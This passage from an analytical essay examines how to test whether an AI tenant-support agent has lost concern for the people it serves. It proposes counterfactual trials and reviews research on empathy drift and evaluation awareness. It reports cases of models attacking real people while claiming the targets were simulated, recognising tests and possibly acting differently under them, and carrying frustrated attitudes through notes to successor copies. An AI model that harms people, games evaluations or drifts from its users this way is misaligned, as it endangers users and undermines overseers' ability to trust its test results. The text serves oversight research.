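An agent can also follow up without being concerned about the tenants. It could send them all the same cheerful message each morning and ignore the replies, and its monthly total of follow-ups would still look excellent. The manager should check what the agent does when a tenant replies that she did fall. If the agent cares about her, it should arrange help and take her next alarm more seriously.

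### How does it take correction?

An agent prone to motivated disbelief should accept that an alarm was false more quickly than it accepts that one was real. This is *asymmetric updating*, giving evidence more weight when it favours one conclusion. To measure it, the manager needs the agent's estimate before and after each outcome.

When real alarms are rare, a fair agent should raise its estimate more after a real alarm than it lowers the estimate after a false one. Suppose a tenant has raised 20 alarms, two of them real, so the agent puts the chance that her next alarm is real at 10%. If the next one is false, the estimate falls to 2 in 21, a drop of about half a percentage point. If it is real, the estimate rises to 3 in 21, a gain of more than four points. The rise should be nine times as large as the fall because a real emergency was the more surprising result. An agent that moved its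 estimate one point each way would be giving far too little weight to the emergencies it missed, even though it would seem even-handed.

The error can be large even if the agent records every outcome correctly. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms were real, but the agent sets aside half of those as one-off accidents that are irrelevant to future risk. That leaves 15 real alarms out of 85, or 18%. This is below the 20% threshold from the earlier example, so leaving out the one-offs results in silence instead of a visit. The manager can count how often the agent uses explanations such as "isolated incident" and check whether it ever uses them for false alarms.

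Nurses also revise their level of concern upwards. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that a nurse who had just rescued a patient would respond faster to that patient's later alarms, but they had too few such cases to test this. In the later study, Healio reports, nurses responded in 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm from the same patient had needed intervention and in 10.7 minutes if not.

An agent can revise unevenly without having lost concern. It visits only some of the people who call, so it learns about fewer missed emergencies than wasted visits. The manager should therefore compare the change per known outcome, not the total over the year. Some emergencies, such as a fall on a newly polished floor, also provide little evidence about the next alarm. A designer may also have given the agent a learning rule that responds too weakly to rare events, in which case the agent should be just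 as slow to learn from rare events that would save it work.

Fair updating can rule out motivated disbelief, but not a lower care weight. An agent that cares less may accept that the tenant was on the floor, raise its estimate by the right amount, and stay silent again the next time.

### The patterns side by side

Several patterns can share one cause, so the manager shouldn't count each one as separate evidence. A broken phone line, for instance, would stop both checks and follow-up calls. The predictions below come from the rule for helping and the routes to lost concern already described, and nobody has tested them together on a working agent.

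| Pattern in the log | Recalibration | Erosion | Honest miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose alarms the agent ignores | Unreliable ones, or those of people who can wait or want less help | Anyone's, or those of tenants who are tiring or unpleasant | Those that a faulty sensor or poor data make look false |
| Response to graver distress | Stronger, and unchanged where signals are still reliable | Often still stronger, but moderate needs drop out | Depends on the error, such as mistaking quiet for calm |
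| Quiet nights compared with quiet nights in the first month | The same, if a shortage was the reason | Less help | Less help wherever the error applies |
| Checks when unsure | Continue while they are worth the effort | Stop sooner | Continue, unless the agent is wrongly certain |
| Saved effort | Goes to greater needs, or is a real saving | Goes to speed, praise or other tasks | May go to the wrong people |
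| Follow-up on ignored alarms | Usual, and the answers change what happens next | Rare, or for show | Usual, unless the agent is wrongly certain |
| Learning that an ignored alarm was real | Raises its estimate as far as the evidence warrants | Explains the case away, or accepts it and still stays silent | Usually corrects the estimate and helps more |

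## Which controlled tests can separate the two?

Two situations in a log often differ in several ways at once, whereas a counterfactual probe changes only one thing. Agents A and B are a good pair for testing such probes because neither sends a warden to an ordinary alarm. A puts the chance of a crisis at 11% and has a care weight of 1, while B puts it at 43% and has a care weight of 0.4.

### Make the distress certain

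The manager can have a visiting nurse call the agent and say that a tenant is on her kitchen floor, conscious but unable to get up. The agent then decides whether to send a warden. If both agents believe the nurse, p is 1 for both, and any difference in their decisions must come from the other quantities in the rule for helping.

| Situation | b | c | w × p × b for A | w × p × b for B | Who helps? |
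|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | Neither |
| Certain, serious need | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 | Both |
| Certain, smaller need | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | Only A |
| Certain, serious need, costly visit | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4 | Only A |
| Certain, serious need, almost free visit | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | Both |

Both agents help the woman on the floor, so an obvious emergency doesn't expose B's loss of concern. When distress is certain, an agent stays silent only if its care weight is below c / b. That limit is 0.2 for the woman on the floor and 0.5 for a smaller need worth 4 points, such as a window that won't close on a cold night. A need worth 2.2 points would expose any care weight below 0.91, but a fully caring agent that valued the same visit at 1.9 would fail too. Several moderate needs are therefore a safer test than one that a fully caring agent would barely act on.

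An agent that has honestly misjudged p should also start helping again if that error was its only reason for staying silent. The test can therefore distinguish lost concern from doubt, but it can't show whether the doubt was justified. To find that out, the manager needs an independent check on how many alarms are real.

The nearest precedent with AI systems is a test in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could continue its own task or abandon it to help a struggling AI peer, whose message the researchers had scripted at five levels of distress. Claude stayed on its task when the peer expressed no more than moderate distress, and nearly always helped when the distress was high or extreme. Cassel and colleagues caution that such results don't show that concern for the peer caused the help. The test also took place at a single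 time, so it can't show whether concern has changed.

### Raise the cost until the agent stops

Suppose the distress is certain and a visit brings 10 points of benefit. The manager raises the burden of the visit in steps, for instance by making the agent postpone more of its paperwork. A stops helping when the burden reaches 10 points, and B stops when it reaches 4. The care weight is the stopping point divided by the benefit, so B's is 4/10, or 0.4.

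The manager can quickly find the cost at which B stops helping by halving the remaining range each time. B refuses at a cost of 5, helps at 2.5, helps at 3.75 and refuses at 4.375. After these four choices, the manager knows B's care weight is between about 0.38 and 0.44.

This works only if the distress is certain. With an ordinary alarm, A would stop at a cost of up to 1.1 and B at up to 1.7, so B would seem to care more.

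What the agent gives up by helping must also be something other than the welfare of tenants. If helping Ines means neglecting Frank, the care weight applies to both of them and cancels out. A second experiment by Cassel and colleagues has this problem. Claude was monitoring conversations between agents and could intervene when one agent was abusing another, but the researchers told it that doing so would leave a certain number of other conversations unreviewed. Claude always intervened when that number was below three and did so less often as it rose towards 200, although the number made a difference in only three of the six conversations they tried. Because the unreviewed conversations might also have contained agents in trouble, the decline could be good triage, and it can't give us a care weight. Cassel and colleagues think it may reflect reasonable calibration.

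A trial in which the agent gives up almost nothing to help is a weak test. An agent that loses 0.1 points by making a visit worth 10 will still make it as long as its care weight is above 0.01, so a loss of concern leads to refusal only when it is nearly total. One such trial is still useful, because a refusal may also mean that the agent doesn't know how to help.

Psychologists have varied costs and benefits in a similar way. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, participants chose between resting and working to reduce electric shocks, either for themselves or for someone else. They worked more often when the effort was small and the reduction was large. They chose to work 71% of the time for the other person and 67% for themselves, but the difference was not significant.

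An agent may also have become less willing to put effort into any task. To check this, the manager can repeat the trials on work that doesn't affect the tenants, such as chasing a refund for the association. If the stopping point has fallen by 60% on both kinds of work, the agent has become averse to effort in general. If it has fallen only on work for the tenants, they have lost importance relative to the agent's other aims. *Aging Increases Prosocial Motivation for Effort* used the same idea with people, estimating separately how steeply effort reduced the value of rewards for oneself and for others.

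### How many choices does an estimate take?

Psychologists use the term *welfare tradeoff ratio*, which is close to the care weight, for how much of their own welfare a person would give up to raise someone else's by a given amount. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) explains that one yes-or-no choice shows only whether the ratio is above or below a threshold. If the ratio could be anywhere from −2 to 3, it takes 9 fixed choices to place it within 0.5 and 49 to place it within 0.1.

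Halving the range takes fewer choices, but a single inconsistent answer can send the search the wrong way. Suppose an agent gives the answer its care weight implies 80% of the time. If the manager tests each of the four costs nine times and takes the majority answer, the search will take 36 trials and end in the right range about 92% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because choices tend to be less consistent near the stopping point.

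A computer can also pick each question to be as informative as possible. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, tested this on people choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Their method reached a retest reliability of 0.9 within 6 to 11 choices. A conventional staircase, which adjusts the offer up or down by a fixed rule, took 27 to 39 choices in two comparisons and had not reached 0.9 after 42 in a third. An agent deciding whether to help may be more or less consistent than these participants, so the manager should measure its reliability directly.

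Small declines take far more trials to detect. If an agent used to help 80% of the time at a certain cost and now helps 60% of the time, the manager needs about 80 trials each on the earlier and current versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Mapping how often the agent helps across a range of costs could take several hundred trials. *Psychophysical measurements in children* suggests that a full response curve in a perception experiment may need more than 100 trials at each of at least five stimulus levels.

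With that many trials, the manager can also tell an uncaring agent from an erratic one. An agent that helps at random half the time might look uncaring when helping takes little effort and generous when it takes a lot. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* fitted a model with one number for how steeply effort reduces the value of helping and another for how consistent a person's choices are.

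The manager can learn more from each choice by letting the agent decide how much to help. Suppose x units of help give the tenant 20x points and use up 10x² points. An agent that follows the rule for helping picks the x that maximizes w × 20x − 10x², which is x = w. A picks 1 and B picks 0.4, so one decision from each is enough to show its w.

Qi and colleagues built a slider on this principle for people to divide imaginary payoffs between themselves and someone they knew. Two responses about the same person correlated at 0.86 among the 30 participants analysed. A second experiment shifted the slider's range to check whether people were just choosing a position that looked kind, and the 16 participants analysed mostly followed the payoffs. However, many favoured the point where both people got the same amount, which makes their ratios harder to interpret. An agent could likewise favour a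 round figure, such as an hour's visit.

### Compare the agent with its earlier self

A stopping point of 4 is evidence of lost concern only if it used to be higher. The manager may believe a visit is worth 10 points when the agent has always, reasonably, valued it at 4. A fully caring agent would then stop at 4 and look exactly like B.

A baseline from early deployment removes this error. If the agent stopped at 4 in its first month and still does, it has lost no concern, whatever the visit is really worth. If it stopped at 10 and now stops at 4, its care weight has fallen by 60%, provided its view of the benefit hasn't changed. The manager should save a complete copy of the agent early on, including its memory and learned values, and later run identical trials on the saved copy and the current one. Several early copies would be better, since the first weeks may be unusual, as they seemed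 to be for the medical students who at first rated pain so highly.

The trials should include some in which nobody will thank or rate the agent, so that a desire for praise doesn't inflate the baseline.

### Remove the shortage or withdraw the request

If the agent blames a shortage of wardens, the manager can put a third warden on duty, tell the agent, and present a moderate need. An agent that held back only because of the shortage should return to its first-month behaviour straight away. B would still ignore a need worth 4 points when a visit subtracts 2. Visits should still subtract some points after the warden is added, because B would help too if they didn't.

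*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment that instead made a resource scarcer. AI agents with tasks of their own could also do favours for another agent. When they had 15 turns for each task, the favour rate was 86%. It fell to 43% with 8 turns and to zero with 4, while the agents still completed 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers told agents with 4 turns to help when possible, the rate rose to 87%, so the agents had been able to help but had put their own work first. The manager could use the same instruction to check whether an agent is able to help, but obeying it would not show concern.

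For an agent that says it is respecting someone's wishes, the equivalent test is to have the person change their mind. Suppose a tenant asked the agent in March to stop its evening calls, and in June a warden notes that the tenant misses them. A call would now have a benefit to her of 2 points and a downside of 1 point. With a care weight of 1, the agent should start calling again, or at least ask whether she wants it to. With a weight of 0.4, the weighted benefit is only 0.8, less than the downside, so the agent changes nothing. The warden's note should be a remark rather than an instruction, because an agent might obey an instruction just to please her. The manager should also have a warden note that another tenant would like fewer calls, to see whether the agent responds to both hints equally readily.

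This proposed test should use simulated tenants or people who really have changed their minds, because asking a lonely tenant to pretend would be unkind and misleading.

### Introduce someone with no history

A new tenant has no history of false alarms or requests. If the agent cut back because of what particular tenants did, it should answer her first alarm as readily as it answered anyone's in its first month, while an agent that has come to care less about everyone should answer less readily.

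This test is also a proposal, and its simplest form fails to separate A from B. A learned that only 4% of disturbances in the building are crises and can reasonably apply that rate to a newcomer, so it sends no one to her. B doesn't send anyone either. The manager can fix this by placing the newcomer in a different building and giving both agents good evidence that the rate there is 20%. A's product then rises to 4.3 and it sends a warden, while B's stays at 1.7.

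An agent that treats a newcomer well may still have stopped caring about Derek in particular because he swears at it. The newcomer should also resemble the existing tenants in everything except history. In a resource-sharing test by Cassel and colleagues, Claude gave resources 51% of the time to a peer running GPT-5.5 under the label Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time to a peer running Opus 4.8 under the label GPT-5.5. A different name can evidently change how an agent treats someone, even when nothing else suggests that it should.

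### Offer information at a price

Before deciding on a visit, the agent could give up points to find out for certain whether the tenant is in trouble. With an ordinary alarm, A and B would give up almost the same amount, because B's higher estimate of the chance of trouble makes up for its lower concern. The answer is worth 0.11 × (10 − 2), or about 0.89 points, to A and 0.43 × (4 − 2), or about 0.86 points, to B.

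The manager therefore has to give both agents the same odds first. In a proposed version of the test, both learn from a source they trust that one in ten alerts from a new batch of sensors was real. The answer is now worth 0.8 points to A and 0.2 to B, so if getting it uses up 0.5 points, only A asks for it.

The manager can test for motivated disbelief instead by offering the agent free information. Neither A nor B has any reason to refuse it, because knowing the truth can only improve their choices. An agent that refuses may be protecting a comfortable belief. But *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* found that people decline free information for many reasons. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% chose to remain ignorant of the consequences. That fell to 20.4% when their own money was not at stake,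 and to 13.5% when there was no conflict to resolve. To allow for this, the manager could also count how often the agent turns down free information about something dull, such as boiler parts.

### Give a fresh copy the old records

The manager can also give the year's records to the copy saved in the first month and see how much evidence it then requires before sending someone. If the base rate in A's records is 4%, the saved copy should arrive at A's threshold, a likelihood ratio of 6, so the evidence can account for A's silence. If the base rate in B's records is 20%, the copy should keep the original threshold of 1, and B's threshold of 4 would need some other explanation.

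A match doesn't prove that the agent still cares. An agent that misread those records as showing a base rate of 10% and lost half its concern would also have a threshold of 6. If the old agent stopped checking on people, the fresh copy may agree with it only because both learned from the same incomplete records.

The copy should get the original recordings and ambulance reports, without notes such as "she was exaggerating". The manager should also remove the old agent's own actions, because the copy may imitate them. Research on *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal its developers gave it, supports this. In one experiment in the *Technical Report* (2025), researchers replaced an agent's earlier messages and tool use with random strings. The more examples of its earlier behavior the agent could see, the more it drifted, which suggests that it was copying the pattern.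 *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models in a simulated stock-trading task consistently resisted drift in the original setup, but context could often still make them drift.

A fresh copy that reads that the old agent ignored a hundred alarms might therefore ignore the next one just to continue the pattern. To test this, the manager can give one copy the records without the old agent's actions and another copy the full records. If only the second copy becomes less responsive, the cause is probably the old agent's habits rather than the facts about the tenants.

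This precaution is especially important for an agent whose underlying model doesn't change after release. A fresh copy of such an agent is the same model with an empty memory, so giving it the old agent's full memory would recreate the old agent. The goal-drift experiments are a partial precedent, but using a fresh copy to separate learning from lost concern is a proposal.

### When the agent doesn't accept the evidence

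Several of these tests assume that the agent believes what the manager tells it. Suppose an agent with a care weight of 1 thinks the nurse's report has only a 15% chance of being true. The product is 1.5, below the cost of 2, so the agent stays silent. A manager who assumed that p was 1 would wrongly conclude that the agent's care weight was below 0.2. The agent may not have lost any concern if it has good reason to doubt the nurse. If its disbelief is motivated, it has lost concern, but the loss shows up in its estimate of p rather than in its care weight.

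A test can also wrongly clear an agent whose disbelief is motivated. Such disbelief depends on ambiguity, and a test removes the ambiguity if it makes the distress certain. An agent that dismisses muffled crying every night might send help at once when a nurse confirms the distress by phone, pass the test, and go back to dismissing the crying the next evening.

Asking an agent what it believes may not be enough, because its answers can differ from the assumption it acts on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked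 in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The study didn't test care for someone in distress, and it doesn't establish that the model was avoiding an unwelcome belief.

One way to detect motivated disbelief is to keep the evidence the same and change only how many points the agent loses by acting on it. The manager plays the same ambiguous recording to several copies of the agent, tells each copy a different point deduction for a visit, and asks how likely it is that the tenant is in trouble. The deduction has no bearing on whether the tenant has fallen. If the estimate is 45% when the deduction is 1 point and 20% when it is 20 points, either the agent's belief depends on what it would have to do, or the agent is reporting something other than its belief. People's stated confidence also shifts with payoffs, so the manager should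 compare the result with the first-month copy's.

The manager can also infer what the agent believes from a choice that doesn't affect its workload. For instance, the agent might have time to fill in only one of two equally short forms, either a hospital referral, which is useful only if the fall is real, or a fault report, which is useful only if it isn't. An agent that prepares the referral but declines to send a warden probably believes the tenant has fallen. These two checks are also proposals.

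### How staged distress can spoil the test

If the manager stages emergencies for the working agent, the agent may learn that emergencies are often staged. Suppose visiting nurses report ten real falls in a year and the manager arranges ten false reports. An agent that finds this out should think the next report is as likely to be false as true. For a need worth 4 points, the product for agent A is then 1 × 0.5 × 4 = 2, which no longer exceeds the cost. A caring agent would fail the test because of the earlier tests, and would also be slower to help the next tenant who really falls.

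To avoid this, the manager can test a *branched copy*, a copy of the agent taken at one moment and run separately. It has the agent's memory and learned values, but nothing from the test goes back to the agent on duty. The test also doesn't require a real warden to leave a real tenant.

Branched copies also allow every trial to start from the same state. In *Effort Expenditure Reduces Prosocial Decision‐Making*, people gave less after exerting effort, possibly because they were tired. An agent may not tire in that sense, but it could still answer the seventh request in a row differently from the first because it has seen its own earlier refusals. The manager can instead give each of seven copies a single request, with one level of burden. The scenarios should still vary in their details, because seven copies given identical input may answer almost identically, and the manager would learn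 little more than from one copy.

Simulated tenants may sound artificial, so it helps to base the tests on recorded real cases. With the tenant's consent, the manager can replay an alarm from another building up to the point where someone had to decide what to do, then see what the copy does. A hospital record shows what was actually wrong. The agent must not have already handled or read about the case. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic similarly bases some of its test scenarios on real internal transcripts and backs them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't think realism alone solves the problem, because models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

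### When the agent recognises a test

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

An agent can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about the same model, mainly criticises Anthropic for measuring how often the model was aware of being tested but offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed its behaviour. The support agent's manager would need that estimate.

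To check roughly whether the agent behaves differently when tested, the manager can run the same case on two separate copies, making one as realistic as possible and announcing the other as a test. If the agent helps much more after the announcement, it is sensitive to evaluation, and its other good results deserve less trust. If the two results are the same, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised both cases as tests. The manager can therefore also search the log for real events that resemble the test, such as nights when a nurse rang about a fall, and compare what the agent did then with what it did in the test.

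An agent that expects to be watched is more likely to act kindly than unkindly, so the manager usually learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. The exception is when the agent correctly concludes that the tenant is simulated. Nobody is suffering then, so ignoring her is consistent with full concern for real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in one. Their recommendation seems right when the agent has poor grounds for suspecting a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. An agent that ignores a sobbing tenant because "this is probably a test" might reason the same way about a real one.

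### In what order should the manager test?

It makes sense to start with the tests that could end the inquiry in a few trials and leave those that need many until later. The manager should run each test on branched copies and on the first-month copy.

1. Put another warden on duty and cancel any requests for space. If the agent goes back to its earlier behaviour with moderate needs, the shortage or the requests probably explain the decline.
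2. If it doesn't, make the distress certain and again use moderate needs. If the agent now helps as often as the first-month copy does, any large fall in its care weight is unlikely, and the manager should examine its beliefs.
3. If it still helps less, check that it accepts the evidence, using the two forms or a similar choice. Then raise the cost in steps to estimate how far the care weight has fallen.
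4. To examine its beliefs, vary the cost of a visit while asking for estimates of need, and offer free information. Unusual results on either point towards motivated disbelief.
5. Give a fresh copy the original records, and have wardens check a random sample of the alarms that the agent ignored. The copy shows what a caring agent would conclude from the records, and the checks show whether that conclusion is true.

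The manager can test the agent with the newcomer if its explanation is about particular tenants, and with priced information if the results of the cost trials are unclear.

The answer may well remain unclear. If the trials put the care weight between 0.5 and 1, more trials with obvious emergencies won't narrow that range. When distress is certain and the benefit is 10, the manager should concentrate on costs between 5 and 10, where agents with care weights in that range behave differently from one another. If the agent does well in every test but the log still looks bad, the manager should suspect that the agent recognises the tests, and rely more on recorded cases and random checks.

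The tenants can't wait for the result, but the manager can decide what to do about their alarms without knowing the agent's motives. If the true base rate is 20%, answering all 420 alarms in a thousand disturbances brings 1,800 points of benefit, minus 840 points for answering them, a net gain of 960. If the rate is 4%, answering all 324 alarms loses 288 points. On these figures, the wardens should answer every alarm for now if the chance that the rate is 20% is more than about 23%. If a miss would do much more harm than the 10 points assumed here, a smaller chance is enough.

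If there aren't enough wardens for that, the agent can still ring every tenant whose alarm it would otherwise dismiss. The first-month copy could also review the dismissals, and a person could decide the cases where the two disagree. The manager should also remove any speed target or praise that might be drawing the agent away from the tenants, which is worth doing whether or not the agent has lost concern. Testing again a few weeks later, on a new branched copy, would show whether the stopping point has moved.

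## What has been measured in today's AI systems?

Today's language-model agents are not brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense. A language model produces text using billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set during training and normally don't change after release. Over a month of work, only the *context* changes, which is the text the model reads before each reply. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes from earlier sessions. An unrewarded visit therefore can't wear away such an agent's desire to help, though it could in an agent that never stops learning.

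The care weight can still fall, because it only describes choices. If a model with a long context acts as though a tenant counts for less, its care weight is lower in that context, even though its parameters are the same. A fresh conversation might restore it. Researchers can therefore use current systems to study some of the ways support declines and to test how well their measures detect this, but not to learn how quickly a brain-like agent would change over a year.

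### Support over a long conversation

In some recent studies of emotional support, one language model plays the distressed user and another scores the replies. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way on 100 user profiles. Conversations lasted up to 15 turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. The scorer rated the support from the user's point of view on ten scales from 1 to 5.

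Ye and colleagues followed one model, Doubao-Pro, turn by turn. Its score for avoiding repetition fell markedly, and its other scores drifted slightly downwards. Recalibration is an unlikely explanation, since replies that suited the user's changing needs should have scored as well as before. But the decline doesn't show that the model gave the user less weight either, because it may have run out of things to say or copied the phrasing of its earlier replies.

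The true decline may also be larger than the measured one, because simulated users could leave early and mostly did so because the support wasn't helping. Suppose half the conversations score 4 and half score 2, and all the low-scoring ones end before turn ten. The average rises from 3 to 4 although no conversation has improved. Even if each remaining conversation had lost half a point, the average would have risen to 3.5.

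There is better evidence about one cause of decline, an instruction losing influence as a conversation grows. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) compared three versions each of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, at 2, 6 and 10 turns. The first was unmodified. The second had a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the context) describing the empathy each kind of task called for. The third had an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on empathetic conversations.

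In conversations about distressing, social and personal situations, Llama averaged 0.27 out of 1 unmodified, 0.66 with the instruction and 0.87 with the adapter. Phi averaged 0.22, 0.49 and 0.77. The adapters' scores held up best as conversations lengthened, while the instruction's effect faded, especially in Phi. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this partly to the length of their instructions, whose influence weakened as other text accumulated. Each less empathetic reply then became part of the context for the next, which compounded the drift.

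If an instruction is what made a model attend to the user, the model's care weight could fall as the instruction's influence fades. But this study measured only how empathetic the replies were, not what the model would give up to help. A developer could test this explanation by repeating the instruction late in the conversation. If the empathy returns at once, the developer should probably fix the prompt before retraining the model.

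Some of the decline might be welcome. In one example, a user just diagnosed with cancer then asks how a type of immunotherapy works. The unmodified model gives only technical details, while the one with the adapter keeps offering comfort. Some patients would prefer the facts at that point. In the real conversations the study is based on, people wanted much more empathy when they were distressed than when they were learning a skill.

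### Sounding caring without helping

A model can also go on sounding warm while it does the user less and less good. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, try to detect this by scoring the whole course of a conversation. They describe what a simulated user lacks with three numbers, for being understood, being comforted and being able to act. Each reply changes these numbers, and its score is

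size of the change × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the direction the user needs. Suppose a user needs only practical help. A practical reply of size 3 scores 3, and a purely comforting reply of the same size scores 0. A reply that is equal parts comfort and practical help scores about 2.1.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with hollow ones, such as emotional platitudes or motivational slogans. The score fell by 4.36 on average, while a measure of strength that ignored direction rose by 1.65. A manager who counted warm phrases could therefore record an improvement when the replies had stopped helping.

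The method's scores also depend on the user's priorities. When Zhang and colleagues left 251 replies unchanged but reversed some of the users' priorities, the score fell in 72.5% of cases. So an agent that changes how it treats a tenant may be responding to a change in what she wants.

On 30 mostly difficult scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 107.2 overall, Gemini 3 Pro 99.8 and GPT-4o 33.7. Several models in the middle of the ranking got stuck repeating reassurances to the user. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cautious training, which favours soothing words over riskier attempts to change anything. If so, the models had this habit before the conversation began, and the repetition is not evidence that they came to care less during it.

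In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 people rated 695 of their own conversations with language models, and a single poor reply substantially lowered their rating of the whole conversation. Averaging scores across replies can hide the one that mattered most, and a good average over a year can hide a few terrible conversations.

### When the user becomes more upset

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept conversations to about six turns and varied whether the simulated user's emotions escalated in stages. The study ran 298 scenarios with five models under both conditions, producing 2,980 conversations. Many of the simulated users were excusing their own or others' wrongdoing, unlike a frightened tenant.

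A breakdown could be stock sympathy, contradictory moral advice, a refusal repeated word for word, or a failure to notice rising anger. The table gives the share of conversations with at least one breakdown.

| Model | Without staged escalation | With staged escalation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79% | 91% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 91% | 96% |
| Cosmo-3B | 96% | 97% |
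| Emotional-Llama-8B | 97% | 97% |

Conversations were equally long in both conditions, so length can't explain the increase. Someone who saw only that a model did worse at turn six than at turn one might blame the long context, even if the cause was that the user had become harder to help.

The escalating users became angrier until about the fourth turn, then used more neutral language as they gave up on the conversation. A model that judged distress by tone could mistake this withdrawal for calm and respond less. That would be honest miscalibration, like the support agent's error about tenants with flat, quiet voices. Deng and colleagues didn't ask the models how upset they thought the users were, so we can't tell from the results whether the models missed the distress or noticed it and responded badly.

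### OpenAI's figures on long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI says this happens because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so the training's influence on the replies must be what weakens. Shayegani and colleagues found that trained empathy lasted better than prompted empathy, but only over ten turns.

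Better learning would not justify a dangerous answer to a user who is still suicidal, but the model might have come to believe that she was asking on behalf of a character in a novel. A developer could copy the conversation up to just before the bad reply and ask the model how likely the user is to be in danger. A low estimate would suggest that the model had misjudged the danger, while a high one would point to lost concern or a failed safeguard. However, the estimate a model reports may differ from the one it acts on.

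The figures have improved a good deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports reliability above 95% in long conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail in them. The latest figures are in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. In extended simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

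The 99% is a share of responses, so the risk of at least one failure grows as a conversation gets longer. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 40% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in a few difficult conversations, so the real share is likely lower. But a support agent might exchange thousands of messages with one tenant in a year.

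Some failures happen because the model lacks information. A question about medicines may look harmless unless the model knows that the same person wrote about suicide last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry such facts into later conversations for a limited time. With these summaries and further training, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within single long conversations, a related update improved the rate by 50%, which could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Any earlier failures caused by missing facts were honest miscalibration. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra also responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when only the wider context reveals the danger.

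Most of these tests involve acute danger, where lost concern is hardest to detect. Agent B, for example, had a care weight of 0.4 and still sent a warden to the woman on her kitchen floor. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, and presents a benchmark that also includes everyday stress and difficult relationships. Cases of moderate need like these are more promising for detecting a lower care weight, as long as someone runs the same cases early and late in an agent's work.

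### Agents that leave notes for their successors

An agent can work for longer than its context allows by saving notes and reading them in its next session. Through these notes, an experience can affect the agent's behaviour long after the conversation has ended.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports on 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played a worker summarising a technical document. In half the sessions, the manager soon accepted the work. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, saying only that it still didn't fully meet the requirements. The experiment also varied the workers' pay, how polite the manager was and whether poor performers might be shut down.

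Afterwards, each model answered a survey about politics and work. Models that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was small, about 2% to 5% of the scale. The largest effect was 0.6 standard deviations, in Sonnet. If the answers were roughly normally distributed, Sonnet expressed more faith in about 73% of its sessions with easy work than in its average session with repetitive work. Pay and the manager's manners made no large difference.

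In a follow-up with 320 sessions, models wrote notes for future copies of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New copies then read the notes and did the easy version of the work. Copies whose predecessors had done the repetitive work still expressed more radical attitudes on average.

The experiment didn't measure how the models treated a person in need, so it isn't evidence of erosion. The models may have been playing a frustrated worker, which the experiment's write-up presents as a serious possibility. They had also learned something true about their manager, which could justify less trust in that manager, though hardly a belief that society needs radical restructuring. The experiment is still relevant to the support agent because it shows how notes could pass an attitude from one session to the next. In one note, a Gemini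 model advised its successor to look for ways to object and, failing that, to guard against frustration and just do the task. A similar note about a tenant who complains every night could make the support agent more distant in the next session before she says anything.

A successor might also respond less even without a discouraging note, because an agent that reads a log of past actions may copy them, as in the goal-drift experiments described earlier.

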